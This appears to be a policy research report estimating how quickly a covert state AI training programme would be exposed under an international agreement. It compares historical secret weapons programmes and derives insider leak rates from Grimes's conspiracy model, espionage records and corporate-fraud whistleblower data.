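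| Iraq | secret nuclear facilities | inspections after its defeat in 1991 |
| North Korea | undeclared nuclear sites | American tips to the IAEA |
| Iran | several undeclared sites | mostly tips from intelligence agencies |
| Syria | a nuclear reactor | a tip from Western intelligence, after Israel had bombed it |
| Libya | secret nuclear facilities | partly its own disclosure, after its incentives changed |
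| India | preparations for a nuclear test | the test itself, in May 1974 |

The IAEA investigated undeclared facilities that turned out to be real in four countries. In all but Iraq, it did so mainly or entirely because an intelligence agency had told it where to look. Routine inspections never provided the main lead to a hidden site, although they did show that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Iran declared one of its plants itself, but reportedly only after learning that Western intelligence knew about it.

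These cases don't show how often the first lead came from a person. Intelligence agencies publish little about their methods, which reportedly include spying, monitoring trade and studying satellite images. A tip that reached the IAEA as a set of coordinates may have begun with any of these. The tables also leave out two cases that would raise the count of programmes exposed by insiders. By most accounts, a senior scientist told the United States about Taiwan's nuclear weapons work, and a former technician described Israel's to a British newspaper.

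Purchases and paperwork seem more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought materials to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed their purpose as acid filtration. Iran said nothing had happened at one location over a certain period, but commercial satellite images contradicted this. Baker thinks such episodes show how hard it can be for a state to invent a credible cover story, even with time to prepare.

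Nuclear inspectors can also find physical residue, which training a model does not leave. Samples they took at three suspected sites in Iran contained particles of man-made uranium, which Iran struggled to explain. Once the chips used for training have switched to other work, the evidence is in the records, the model itself and people's memories, so witnesses would probably matter more than in nuclear cases.

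### Whether small programmes last longer

The three programmes with headcounts don't show small programmes staying hidden longer than large ones, which would be expected if every person who knows a secret adds to the risk. South Africa's programme had about 70 people and had accumulated only about 400 person-years when foreign governments first suspected it, five or six years after it began. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands and ran for eight years before the anthrax outbreak drew suspicion. A defector confirmed the programme ten years after that. The Soviet Union heard about the atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project had hired anyone.

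Other differences between the programmes probably hid the effect of size. South Africa had to drill deep shafts in open desert, where two superpowers' satellites could see them. Biopreparat did much of its work indoors, in a closed country, and looked like a drug company. The Manhattan Project had a rival with well-placed sympathisers. Three cases are too few to separate these influences, especially when the headcounts for one of them differ by more than a factor of two.

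How soon a secret programme is exposed may depend as much on what the work requires as on how many people do it. Allison and Herzog explain that enriching uranium usually takes large plants or produces detectable emissions, whereas assembling a weapon can be done in a small laboratory and is hard to observe. Governments have therefore concentrated on watching for the uranium. Similarly, a training effort's cluster needs a building, power and cooling that outsiders may notice, while its researchers could work in any office. Satellites and electricity records are best suited to finding the cluster, and insiders are best suited to finding the researchers.

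Security measures can also attract attention. When Armscor began sending uranium from the dismantled bombs back for storage, it posted military guards along the road. This made local people curious, and Armscor withdrew the guards after one resident demanded to know what was going on. Soldiers at the gate of a small AI site that looks like a warehouse could also make people curious.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

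Intelligence agencies have also reported programmes that did not exist and overestimated how advanced others were. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American forecasts of nuclear weapons programmes, describes overestimates of some countries' progress and underestimates of others'. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* notes that earlier studies of American intelligence found more overestimates than underestimates, but its own comparison finds that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate, except when they expected one country's programme to provoke another's.

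British assessments of India's nuclear capability included errors in both directions. In July 1965, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reported that India could test a bomb within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which the study considers an overestimate. In 1969 the committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years, and India's test came five years and four months later. A second report in 1969 predicted at least six months' warning of a full-scale test, but added that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice and probably conceal it for some time. No warning came in 1974, although a December 1973 report had said that India might develop explosives for peaceful purposes, which is how India described its test.

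*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* found that knowing more about a government's intentions did not in itself make an assessment more accurate. This is a little discouraging for a verifier who hopes to learn from insiders, because an insider often knows more about what her superiors say they intend than about anything else. An insider who can name a building or a date gives the verifier something to check.

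The most damaging false alarm came before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq still had unconventional weapons programmes. The Iraqi government had been deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran, which most likely influenced the estimate. It had also deceived inspectors before 1991 and was still not cooperating fully. The inspections had worked, but American intelligence did not accept this. Its analysts had missed a real programme once and may have been too ready to believe they were missing another.

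A similar mistake could easily happen under an AI agreement. A government might refuse to explain a data centre because it does secret but permitted military work there, or because it wants rivals to overestimate its models. A worker might mistake a weather simulation for a training run and report it. The verifier would then need to clear the suspect in a way that even a hostile government would accept, and the Iraqi case suggests that a good inspection may not be enough.

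Some alarms are never resolved. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash that could have been a nuclear explosion, and President Carter appointed a panel of scientists to investigate, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Many suspected South Africa, which has always denied testing a bomb. In its 1993 account, South Africa cited the panel's conclusion that a tiny meteorite had probably hit the satellite. Baker still calls the evidence mixed. If South Africa did test a bomb, de Klerk's disclosure was incomplete and at least part of the secret has lasted more than 45 years.

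### Programmes that nobody found

Both tables can include only programmes that came to light. If others stayed secret, the tables understate a state's chances of keeping a programme secret. Baker acknowledges this problem but gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes are missing.

Baker's first reason is that states usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, and both depend on other countries knowing about the weapons. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired them, all but Israel and South Africa announced it fairly quickly. His second reason is that new leaders or new circumstances can lead a state to reveal an old secret, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

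The first reason applies more to finished weapons than to unfinished ones. A state that starts a small programme and abandons it has nothing to deter anyone with, and may be embarrassed by the attempt. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the NPT, and several of them never got close to building one. Other states may have got no further and gone unnoticed.

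South Africa's case gives only weak support to both reasons. Its government wanted to deter an attack by keeping everyone uncertain, and planned to reveal the bombs to a Western power only if the country was in serious danger. The danger passed, so it never had to. A new president then ended the programme, but he waited more than three years to admit to it, and did so under pressure from the press, the opposition and the presence of inspectors. Without the treaty and the political transition, the world might still have only a satellite photograph of holes in the desert and a flash whose cause is disputed.

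A verifier needs to know about a programme while it is running, but Baker's argument, even where it holds, concerns only whether a secret comes out eventually. South Africa disclosed its arsenal after it had built and destroyed all of it, and Yeltsin admitted the existence of Biopreparat some 20 years after it began.

The argument is weaker still for AI. A state could use a secret model for research, military planning or breaking into other countries' computers without announcing it. An announcement would bring little prestige and prove that the state had broken its word. AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which a worldwide network of sensors can now detect. That network has picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. Because so few companies make the chips, the verifier has one advantage that nuclear inspectors lack, but only for chips made after it starts counting.

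## A formula for how fast shared secrets leak

Past weapons programmes differed in too many ways for their history to show how much the number of insiders matters. A mathematical model can isolate the effects of the number of people, the time and the leak rate, p, but the value of p has to come from real cases.

### The basic formula

Suppose N witting people share a secret and each has the same chance, p, of leaking it in any one year. Suppose also that a single leak is enough to expose the secret and that leaks are independent, meaning that whether one person leaks doesn't affect the chance that another does.

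One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all N people stay silent for a year with probability (1 − p)^N, and for t years with probability (1 − p)^(N × t). The exponent, N × t, is the number of person-years.

When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718. The chance of silence is then e^(−N × p × t), and the chance of exposure within t years, L, is whatever remains:

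L = 1 − e^(−N × p × t)

Suppose 100 people keep a secret for five years and p is one in a thousand (a value chosen only for illustration). That is 500 person-years, so N × p × t is 0.5 and the chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. The exact calculation, 1 − 0.999^500, differs by less than 0.02 of a percentage point.

Doubling either the number of people or the time would raise the chance in this example to 63%, which is less than twice 39% because some of the extra leaks would come after the secret was out. The chance reaches 50% when N × p × t equals 0.69, which for this group happens after about seven years.

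The formula is also memoryless, so it gives a group that has kept quiet for ten years the same chance of leaking in the next year as a group that has just formed. MathPages, a mathematics website, derives the same property for machine parts that fail at a constant rate, but it is less obviously true of people.

### Grimes's version

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to put numbers into such a model. David Robert Grimes, a physicist then working in cancer research at the University of Oxford, wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumes that conspirators generally try to keep their secret and that any leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes it. He leaves out discovery by outsiders.

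Grimes first calculates φ, the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He then puts φ into the standard formula for rare, independent events:

L = 1 − e^(−t × φ)

When N × p is small, φ is almost equal to it, and Grimes's equation gives nearly the same answer as the basic formula.

Grimes considers three ways N could change over time. If the deception needs constant upkeep, newcomers replace those who leave and N stays the same. If it concerns a single past event, nobody new has to join, and N falls as the conspirators die, following a standard human mortality curve. In the third case, someone removes conspirators, so N halves at fixed intervals. He thinks this case is unrealistic because the survivors would probably panic. He suggests that p might then grow as fast as N shrinks, which would keep N × p constant and leave the secret no safer.

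He estimates p from three American scandals. The first is PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that spied on internet users, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and left them untreated even after penicillin was known to cure it. Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. The third is the FBI's use of unscientific forensic tests, which Frederic Whitehurst made public in 1998 after writing hundreds of letters to his superiors.

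Grimes assumes that by the time each secret came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Rearranging his equation then gives a minimum value for p. The last column of the table shows what the basic formula gives under the same assumption.

| Case | People assumed | Years | Person-years | Minimum p, Grimes | Minimum p, basic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 × 10^−6 | 3.85 × 10^−6 |
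| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 × 10^−6 | 4.14 × 10^−6 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 2.45 × 10^−4 | 2.31 × 10^−4 |

The counts of people are deliberately high. The NSA count is the agency's whole staff, the Tuskegee count is the recent number of officers in the whole Public Health Service, and the FBI count is a modern figure for all the bureau's forensic staff. The Tuskegee years run from 1947, when doctors began to withhold penicillin, and the FBI years from 1992, when the bureau must have known about the problem. The highest value of p is 60 times the lowest.

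Grimes takes the lowest value, about four in a million, and asks how large a group could be if its chance of exposure must stay below 5%.

| Years | Largest group, Grimes | Largest group, basic formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,521 | 2,508 |
| 10 | 1,257 | 1,254 |
| 15 | 838 | 836 |
| 20 | 628 | 627 |
| 25 | 502 | 501 |
| 30 | 418 | 418 |
| 40 | 313 | 313 |
| 50 | 251 | 250 |
| 100 | 125 | 125 |

(His table has 2,531 in the first row, but his text and equation both give 2,521.) Every row comes to about 12,500 person-years, so the rows all express the same result. With the highest value of p, the limit falls to about 210 person-years, or roughly 40 people for five years.

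These limits are easy to misread. By Grimes's calculation, a plot involving 2,521 people has a 95% chance of lasting five years, but the University of Oxford's press release about the paper, *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), gives that number as the maximum for a plot to last that long. A group of 1,000 would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure with his lowest p, and just under three years with his highest. Grimes writes in his abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, which is true only if p is much higher than his lowest value.

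### Two mistakes in the equation

Three days after the paper came out, a reader posted a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), that began a long argument. The reader pointed out that in the two versions where N shrinks, Grimes had multiplied the whole elapsed time by the final value of φ, as if the group had been that small from the start.

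Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, explains the mistake with one of Grimes's examples, in which 5,000 conspirators halve in number every ten years. After ten years 2,500 are left, and the equation gives the chance of a leak as if there had been 2,500 all along. With the p of five in a million that Grimes used for this example, that chance is 11.7%. Adding up the person-years correctly gives 16.5%.

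The mistake gets worse with time. In Grimes's graph, the chance that this group's secret has come out rises to 12% after 14 years and then falls. That is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. The correct curve rises until it levels off at about 30%, because the group accumulates only about 72,000 person-years however long one waits.

Grimes replied the same morning that the comment was helpful but didn't affect his main results, which assume a constant N. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor at the journal, agreed and added that the mistake had understated the chance of exposure, so correcting it could only strengthen the conclusions. Robbins replied that the mistake was harmless only because Grimes never applied the model to a secret old enough for deaths to matter. He thought little remained without the faulty part except a standard probability curve and three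 unreliable values of p. Bauch countered that nobody seemed to have applied that curve to conspiracies before.

A formal correction published five weeks after the paper, Grimes (2016), *Correction*, replaces t × φ with the sum of φ over the whole period. The original paper said that a group hiding a single past event would pass a 5% chance of exposure at around 650 people, and the correction changes this to 1,328 people within ten years. The two limits aren't directly comparable because the original had no time limit. Over the rest of the conspirators' lives, the corrected equation allows only about 380 people, if they are 40 years old on average, as Grimes assumes.

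The correction left a second mistake in place. The formula for rare events needs a rate, the average number of leaks a year, which can be any size, but Grimes uses φ, a probability, which can't exceed 1. His equation therefore caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, even if millions of people know the secret. MathPages gives a related warning, about machine failures, against confusing two similar quantities that are nearly equal when probabilities are small.

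| N × p | Exposure in the first year, basic formula | Exposure in the first year, Grimes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 47% |
| 5 | 99% | 63% |

This ceiling affected Grimes's results for the largest conspiracies. He assumes that all 411,000 people working for NASA at its peak would have known about a faked moon landing, and calculates a 95% chance of exposure within 3.68 years. For a hidden cancer cure, with 714,000 people, he gets 3.17 years. These times are close because his equation can't reach 95% in less than three years for any number of people. The basic formula gives 1.8 years for the moon landing and one year for the cancer cure.

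The ceiling also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies the model to claims about the pandemic, with p per week instead of per year. It finds an even chance of exposure after five weeks if 2.1 million telecoms employees shared a secret. With p converted to a yearly rate, the same equation would give 36 weeks. The basic formula gives a little over four weeks in either unit.

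Neither mistake matters much for a group the size of a covert AI programme. Even with 400 people who know the secret and Grimes's highest p, N × p is only about 0.1, and the two equations differ by less than half a percentage point in the first year.

### How well the three cases fit

The values of p are much less reliable than the equation. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) argues that the three cases Grimes used can't support his conclusions.

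One objection is that Grimes counts an agency's whole staff rather than only the people who know its secret. Robbins thinks that hundreds or even tens of people may have known about PRISM. If 300 did, p would be about 4 × 10^−4, or 100 times Grimes's value. Grimes accepts that his counts are too high, and chose them because they make p a minimum. But a verifier who multiplied his lowest p by only the number of people who know the secret could greatly underestimate the risk, because that p is based on whole-staff counts.

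Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Whitehurst hadn't taken part in the fraud he exposed, and Buxtun came across the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. Hagen concedes that all three worked inside the institutions involved. This objection matters little to a verifier, because anyone who knows the secret can reveal it, whether or not they agreed to keep it.

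Another problem is that Grimes starts counting the Tuskegee study in 1947, because he considers it ethical until penicillin became available. The doctors had been deceiving the men about their illness since 1932, and counting all 40 years lowers the minimum p for this case to 2.6 × 10^−6. Still, the case is weaker evidence against Grimes than Hagen thinks. Hagen takes it as proof by itself that Grimes is wrong, since it shows that thousands of people can keep a secret for decades. But even with Grimes's lowest p, a group of 6,700 has about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so one such case is not very surprising. Tuskegee was also an unusual secret, because the doctors published their findings in medical journals.

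Hagen's most useful objection is that a leak often fails to expose anything. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information, but none of this had much effect until Snowden produced documents. Before Buxtun succeeded in exposing the Tuskegee study, he had tried repeatedly, and a group of Black professionals had sent an editorial about it to two national newspapers without result. Grimes's p therefore measures how often people succeed in exposing a secret, so attempts must be more common. A verifier might be easier to convince than the public, since a tip only has to be good enough to justify an inspection.

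All these objections except the one about Tuskegee's length suggest that p, or at least the rate at which insiders talk, is higher than Grimes's lowest value. But his choice of cases biases p upward, because all three secrets came out. Including secrets that people have kept would lower p, but as the news site The Correspondent notes, nobody can count those. Grimes acknowledges this bias but expects his generous headcounts to outweigh it, and three cases are too few to show whether they do.

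### Making the model more realistic

The basic formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, that the number of people stays constant and that one leak is enough to expose the secret. The examples below show how changing each assumption affects the same starting case of 100 people, five years and a p of one in a thousand, for which the chance of exposure is 39%. Like this p, all the other rates are invented.

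If different groups have different leak rates, N × p becomes a sum over the groups:

n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + nₖpₖ

Suppose that 20 of the 100 people each have a yearly chance of leaking of four in a thousand, and the other 80 each have a chance of one in four thousand. The sum is 0.08 + 0.02, the same as before, so the chance of a leak is still 39%. But a fifth of the people now account for four fifths of the risk. Someone who studied only the other 80 and applied their rate to everybody would estimate 12%. Partly informed people can be added as another group with its own low rate, which raises the total.

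Outsiders may also discover the effort. If satellites, electricity records and foreign spies together add 0.05 a year to the rate of exposure, the chance of exposure within five years rises to 53%.

When N changes over time, the total number of person-years replaces N × t in the formula. If the number of people who know the secret grows steadily from zero to 100 over the five years, the total is 250 person-years and the chance of a leak is 22%. Using the peak of 100 for the whole period would nearly double that estimate.

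Former members raise the chance of exposure. With 100 posts and 15% of the holders leaving each year, as in the earlier turnover example, people who have left add 187.5 person-years to the original 500. The chance of exposure is then 50% if they are as likely to talk as current staff, and 45% if they are half as likely. Even death doesn't necessarily end the risk because, as Robbins points out, people find lost papers in attics.

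When someone privately tells a spouse or a friend, the secret isn't yet exposed, but one more person could expose it. If everyone who knows tells one new person every ten years on average, and the newcomers behave the same way, the group accumulates about 650 person-years in five years instead of 500. The chance of exposure rises to 48%.

Hagen's point about failed leaks lowers the answer. If the verifier believes only half of the people who talk, the effective p is half as large and the chance falls to 22%. If it always waits for a second, independent source, the chance falls to 9%. But an early leak can encourage others to speak. If a first leak always prompted a second one soon afterwards, the chance would return to nearly 39%. It couldn't go higher, because the first leak would still have to happen without that encouragement.

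Differences between individuals matter little as long as the average rate is right. If each of the 100 people independently has a rate of either 0.2 or 1.8 in a thousand, with equal probability, the result changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because loyal and disloyal people roughly balance out in a group of that size.

Differences in the rate don't balance out if they affect the whole group at once. A programme might have excellent morale, so that everyone's rate is 0.2 in a thousand, or poor morale, so that everyone's is 1.8. If a verifier considers these equally likely, the average p is still one in a thousand, but the chance of exposure within five years is 34% instead of 39%. The programme with poor morale would probably leak early, and further leaks wouldn't raise its chance of exposure, while the other would probably stay secret.

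In this version, a secret that has already lasted a long time is likely to last longer than the basic formula predicts. If five years pass without a leak, the probability that the programme has good morale rises from 50% to 69%, and the verifier's best estimate of p falls by about 30%. The verifier would find it hard to use this, however, because a country with no secret programme would also go years without a leak.

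## What leak rate the evidence supports

If 2,000 people know about a covert programme for three years, that makes 6,000 person-years. With Grimes's lowest value of p, about four in a million, the basic formula gives a 2% chance of exposure. With his highest, about one in four thousand, it gives 77%. A government might accept a 2% risk but would be reckless to accept a 77% one, so a verifier who knows how many people are in on the secret can conclude little without a better estimate of p.

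During the argument that nmrqip started, the paper's editor replied that Grimes's three values were better than none and that later work could add more. Records of espionage, wartime secrets and corporate fraud each allow a rough estimate of the leak rate, but they all share two problems with Grimes's cases.

### Hidden successes and inflated headcounts

Studying only secrets that came out makes p look too high. Suppose ten programmes each involve 3,000 person-years, about the size of Grimes's FBI case, and only one comes to light. A p of 3.5 × 10^−5 would fit that result, because it gives each programme a 10% chance of exposure. But someone who studied only the exposed programme, and assumed as Grimes does that its chance of exposure had reached one half, would estimate p at 2.3 × 10^−4, nearly seven times too high.

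Overcounting the people who know a secret makes the estimated leak rate, p, too low. If only 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, Grimes's calculation gives p = 1.2 × 10^−4, thirty times his own figure.

The estimate from the FBI case depends even more on who is counted as knowing. An official review found that at least 26 of the bureau's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony. If only about 28 people knew of the problem for six years, p is at least 4 × 10^−3. Grimes also tries counting 500 people from 1932, when the laboratory opened, and gets 2 × 10^−5, which is 200 times lower. He rejects this value because nobody could have known about the problem for that long.

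There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A verifier can't do much about secrets it has never heard of, but it can make sure it multiplies p by a count of the same kind of people used to calculate p.

### American spies and clearance holders

A research centre of the US Defense Department keeps a database of espionage cases. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, analyses 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. When they began, 138 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

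The number of clearance holders is harder to establish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* puts it at 4,249,053 in fiscal year 2015. The Federation's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* gives 4.9 million for 2012, which was only the third official count ever made, and notes that there may have been more clearance holders at times during the Cold War. An average of four million over 69 years is a reasonable guess. That makes 276 million person-years, so 138 spies is a rate of 5 × 10^−7 per person-year, or one spy a year for every two million clearance holders.

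In 2013, only 60% of the 5.1 million people eligible for access to classified information had it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million*. If that share held throughout the period, counting only people with access raises the leak rate to about 8 × 10^−7.

The rate also depends on how valuable the secrets are. At the start of the 2016 fiscal year, 1.36 million people held Top Secret clearances. If the numbers were similar from 1990 to 2015, the 26 spies in that period who held Top Secret clearances give a rate of 7 × 10^−7 per holder per year. The 11 who held Secret clearances give a rate of about 1.5 × 10^−7, a fifth as high. The rate is lower still among native-born Americans as a whole, because most have no secrets to pass on. The Cato Institute, a think tank, calculates that about one in 13.1 million spied and was identified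 in an average year between 1990 and 2019, or 8 × 10^−8, even though its count includes commercial spies.

Herbig says there are undoubtedly more spies whom the authorities have not found or have not made public. Some spied for many years before they were caught. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported to Cuba for 17 years, and Kendall Myers of the State Department and his wife Gwendolyn did so for about 30. But even if nine out of ten spies escaped notice, the rate would be below 10^−5.

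Public leaks are rarer still in these data. Herbig profiles eight public leakers, including Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning. Dividing eight by 26 years and four million people gives 8 × 10^−8 per person per year, but the count includes hardly any leakers whom the government did not prosecute.

Neither figure fits staff who know they are working on a covert AI programme, because foreign governments and newspapers would both want to learn that a government is breaking a treaty. Most clearance holders know things like a radar's maintenance schedule, which few foreign governments would pay much for and no newspaper would print.

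The espionage data are more useful for comparing former staff with current staff. Of the 62 spies without a clearance, ten relied on their memory of classified information and two had kept material after losing access. That makes 12 former insiders, compared with 138 current ones. If there were at least as many former clearance holders as current ones, which seems likely over seven decades, a former insider was less than a tenth as likely to start spying. The whistleblower case studies also suggest that former staff pose less risk, since at least 77% of the whistleblowers were insiders who spoke up while still employed. So the earlier turnover example probably overstated the risk from people who had left, because it treated them as equally likely to leak.

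### Bletchley Park and the rule of three

Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German ciphers during the Second World War, is the usual example of a secret kept by many people. By the commonly quoted figures, about 10,000 staff kept it for nearly 30 years, until F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a book about it in 1974.

A record without leaks limits how large p can be, though it doesn't show that p is zero. The chance of no leaks over n person-years is e^(−p × n), which falls to 5% when p × n reaches 3.0. Silence over that period therefore puts p below 3/n with 95% confidence, a bound that statisticians call the rule of three. At Bletchley Park, about 10,000 people kept the secret for 30 years, so n is about 300,000 and p comes out below 10^−5.

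This limit may be too low, because many of the staff were clerks and machine operators who may have understood only their own task. If only one in five knew that Britain was reading German messages, n falls to 60,000 and the limit rises to 5 × 10^−5.

The rule of three also requires a case chosen without knowing how it ended, but Bletchley Park is famous because its staff kept quiet. If 20 secrets of Bletchley's size each had a p of 10^−5, about one would stay secret by luck, and historians would probably write about that one.

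John Cairncross worked at Bletchley Park during the war and passed decoded German messages to Soviet intelligence. If the staff averaged 5,000 over six years of war, one spy in 30,000 person-years gives a foreign discovery rate of about 3 × 10^−5 per person-year. One case can't give a precise rate, but this estimate is three times the limit for public exposure.

The same method shows that a small programme without leaks is only weak evidence of a low leak rate. South Africa's weapons staff accumulated about 2,800 person-years without any known public disclosure by an insider, so the rule of three only puts p below about 1.1 × 10^−3. Every value that Grimes calculated is compatible with that limit, so even if the head of Armscor was right that nobody talked, his staff need not have been unusually loyal.

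### Foreign discovery in two weapons programmes

For the Manhattan Project, suppose the number of people who knew about the bomb grew steadily from zero to 3,000 over three years, for a total of 4,500 person-years. Besides the three Soviet spies at Los Alamos described earlier, the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. Four spies give a rate of about 9 × 10^−4 per person-year. With so few spies, chance alone allows a true rate anywhere between about 2.4 × 10^−4 and 2.3 × 10^−3. Soviet records also mention other sources whose identity is uncertain.

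If the whole workforce averaged 80,000 people, the four spies imply a leak rate of about 1.7 × 10^−5, one fiftieth of the previous estimate. Nobody leaked the bomb to the American public in a form that people recognised, so by the rule of three the rate of public exposure was below 7 × 10^−4 per person who knew.

A yearly leak rate also describes spies like Klaus Fuchs poorly. He was already working for the Soviet Union when he reached Los Alamos, so the risk came with his appointment, however long he stayed. A programme that hires fewer people has fewer chances to hire a spy.

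The number who knew is even less certain for Biopreparat. If it had 30,000 staff and the share with full clearance was 0.7%, as at Vector, about 210 people had officially learned its purpose. Over the 15 years to 1989, that comes to about 3,150 person-years, so Vladimir Pasechnik's defection gives a rate of 3 × 10^−4 per person-year. If five times as many had worked out the purpose for themselves, the rate is about 6 × 10^−5.

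### Employees who report fraud

Corporate fraud is a closer match in one respect, because the people who know about it know that their organisation is doing something forbidden. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each to identify who first revealed it. The company itself revealed 64, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees revealed 17% of the other 152, or about 26. Journalists and industry regulators each revealed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of financial markets, 7%.

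The employees' share may be too low. Dyck and colleagues credit whoever started the chain of events, so for Enron they name the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower. They acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others they credit.

However, all 216 of these frauds came out, and many others never do. After the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny, and misconduct surfaced among them two to three times as often as at other companies. They don't seem to have been less honest beforehand, so perhaps a third to a half of such misconduct normally comes to light.

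Employees revealed 12% of the 216 frauds, which would be about 5% of all frauds, detected or not. Estimating p also requires the duration of a typical fraud and the number of people who know about it. In the 19 whistleblower case studies where the duration is known, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. The number of people is a guess, but 20 to 100 seems reasonable for a large company. These figures give 60 to 300 person-years per fraud and a p of 2 × 10^−4 to 8 × 10^−4. Counting all the employees of a company with 10,000 staff would give a p of less than 2 × 10^−6.

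### The rates side by side

The table gives the chance of a leak per person per year. For secrets that did not become public, the entry is an upper limit from the rule of three.

| Evidence | People counted | Public exposure | Foreign discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes's three scandals | whole staff | 4 × 10^−6 to 2.5 × 10^−4 | not applicable |
| NSA surveillance | 1,000 who might have known | 1.2 × 10^−4 | not known |
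| FBI forensics | 28 analysts | 4 × 10^−3 | not applicable |
| American secrets | clearance holders | 8 × 10^−8 (prosecuted leaks) | 5 × 10^−7 to 8 × 10^−7 |
| Bletchley Park | whole staff | below 10^−5 | 3 × 10^−5 |
| Manhattan Project | those who knew | below 7 × 10^−4 | 9 × 10^−4 |
| South Africa | weapons staff | below 1.1 × 10^−3 | not known |
| Biopreparat | those who knew | not known | 6 × 10^−5 to 3 × 10^−4 |
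| Corporate fraud | those who knew | 2 × 10^−4 to 8 × 10^−4 | not applicable |

The leak rates vary by a factor of about 50,000, mostly because they are based on different groups of people. Nearly all the rates based only on people who knew a damaging secret fall between about 10^−4 and 10^−3, while most of those based on a whole workforce fall between 10^−6 and 10^−5.

A reasonable central estimate is therefore that each witting person has a 3 × 10^−4 chance per year of exposing the secret, whether to the public or to a foreign government. A range of 10^−5 to 10^−3 allows for a group as discreet as Bletchley Park's and for one as thoroughly penetrated by spies as Los Alamos. With 2,000 witting people over three years, the chance of exposure would be 83% at the central estimate, 6% at the bottom of the range and over 99% at the top.

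The whole-workforce rates suit partly informed people better. They may even be a little high, since some of the leaks behind them came from fully informed colleagues. But nobody had asked those workers direct questions, so an inspector who interviews partly informed staff could learn much more than these rates imply.

The central estimate is based mainly on cases that were discovered, and this selection may have made it too high. Undiscovered spies and leaks that investigators attributed to the wrong person bias it downward. How far these errors offset each other is unknown, so the range spans a factor of 100.

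### What raises or lowers the rate

Moral objection seems to matter more for disclosure than for espionage. It motivated at least 87% of the whistleblowers in the case studies. Americans who began spying after 1990 had more mixed motives. According to Herbig, money played a part for 28% of them and divided loyalties for 22%. Screening staff for belief in the programme might therefore do little to prevent espionage.

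*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* also suggests that the risk of a leak is highest soon after someone learns the secret. At least two thirds of its whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. If this is typical, a programme that keeps hiring is more likely to leak than one with stable staff and the same number of person-years, which the basic formula does not account for.

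The case studies can't provide a value for p because nobody counted the colleagues who knew and said nothing. If each whistleblower had ten colleagues who stayed silent for three years, the rate would be about 3 × 10^−2, and with a thousand it would be about 3 × 10^−4.

Rewards appear to make people more willing to speak. In healthcare, where the American government is a large customer, an employee who reports fraud against the government can claim 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants received $46.7 million on average. If the difference is due to the money, a large reward could roughly triple p. A verifier would have to fund the reward itself, since a cheating state won't pay a fine that would cover it.

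Legal protection did less, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. In the case studies, at least 43% of whistleblowers feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. An offer of asylum addresses the fear, but the doubt may be harder to remove. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and rewarded only 47 whistleblowers, so a sincere informant could reasonably expect a long wait.

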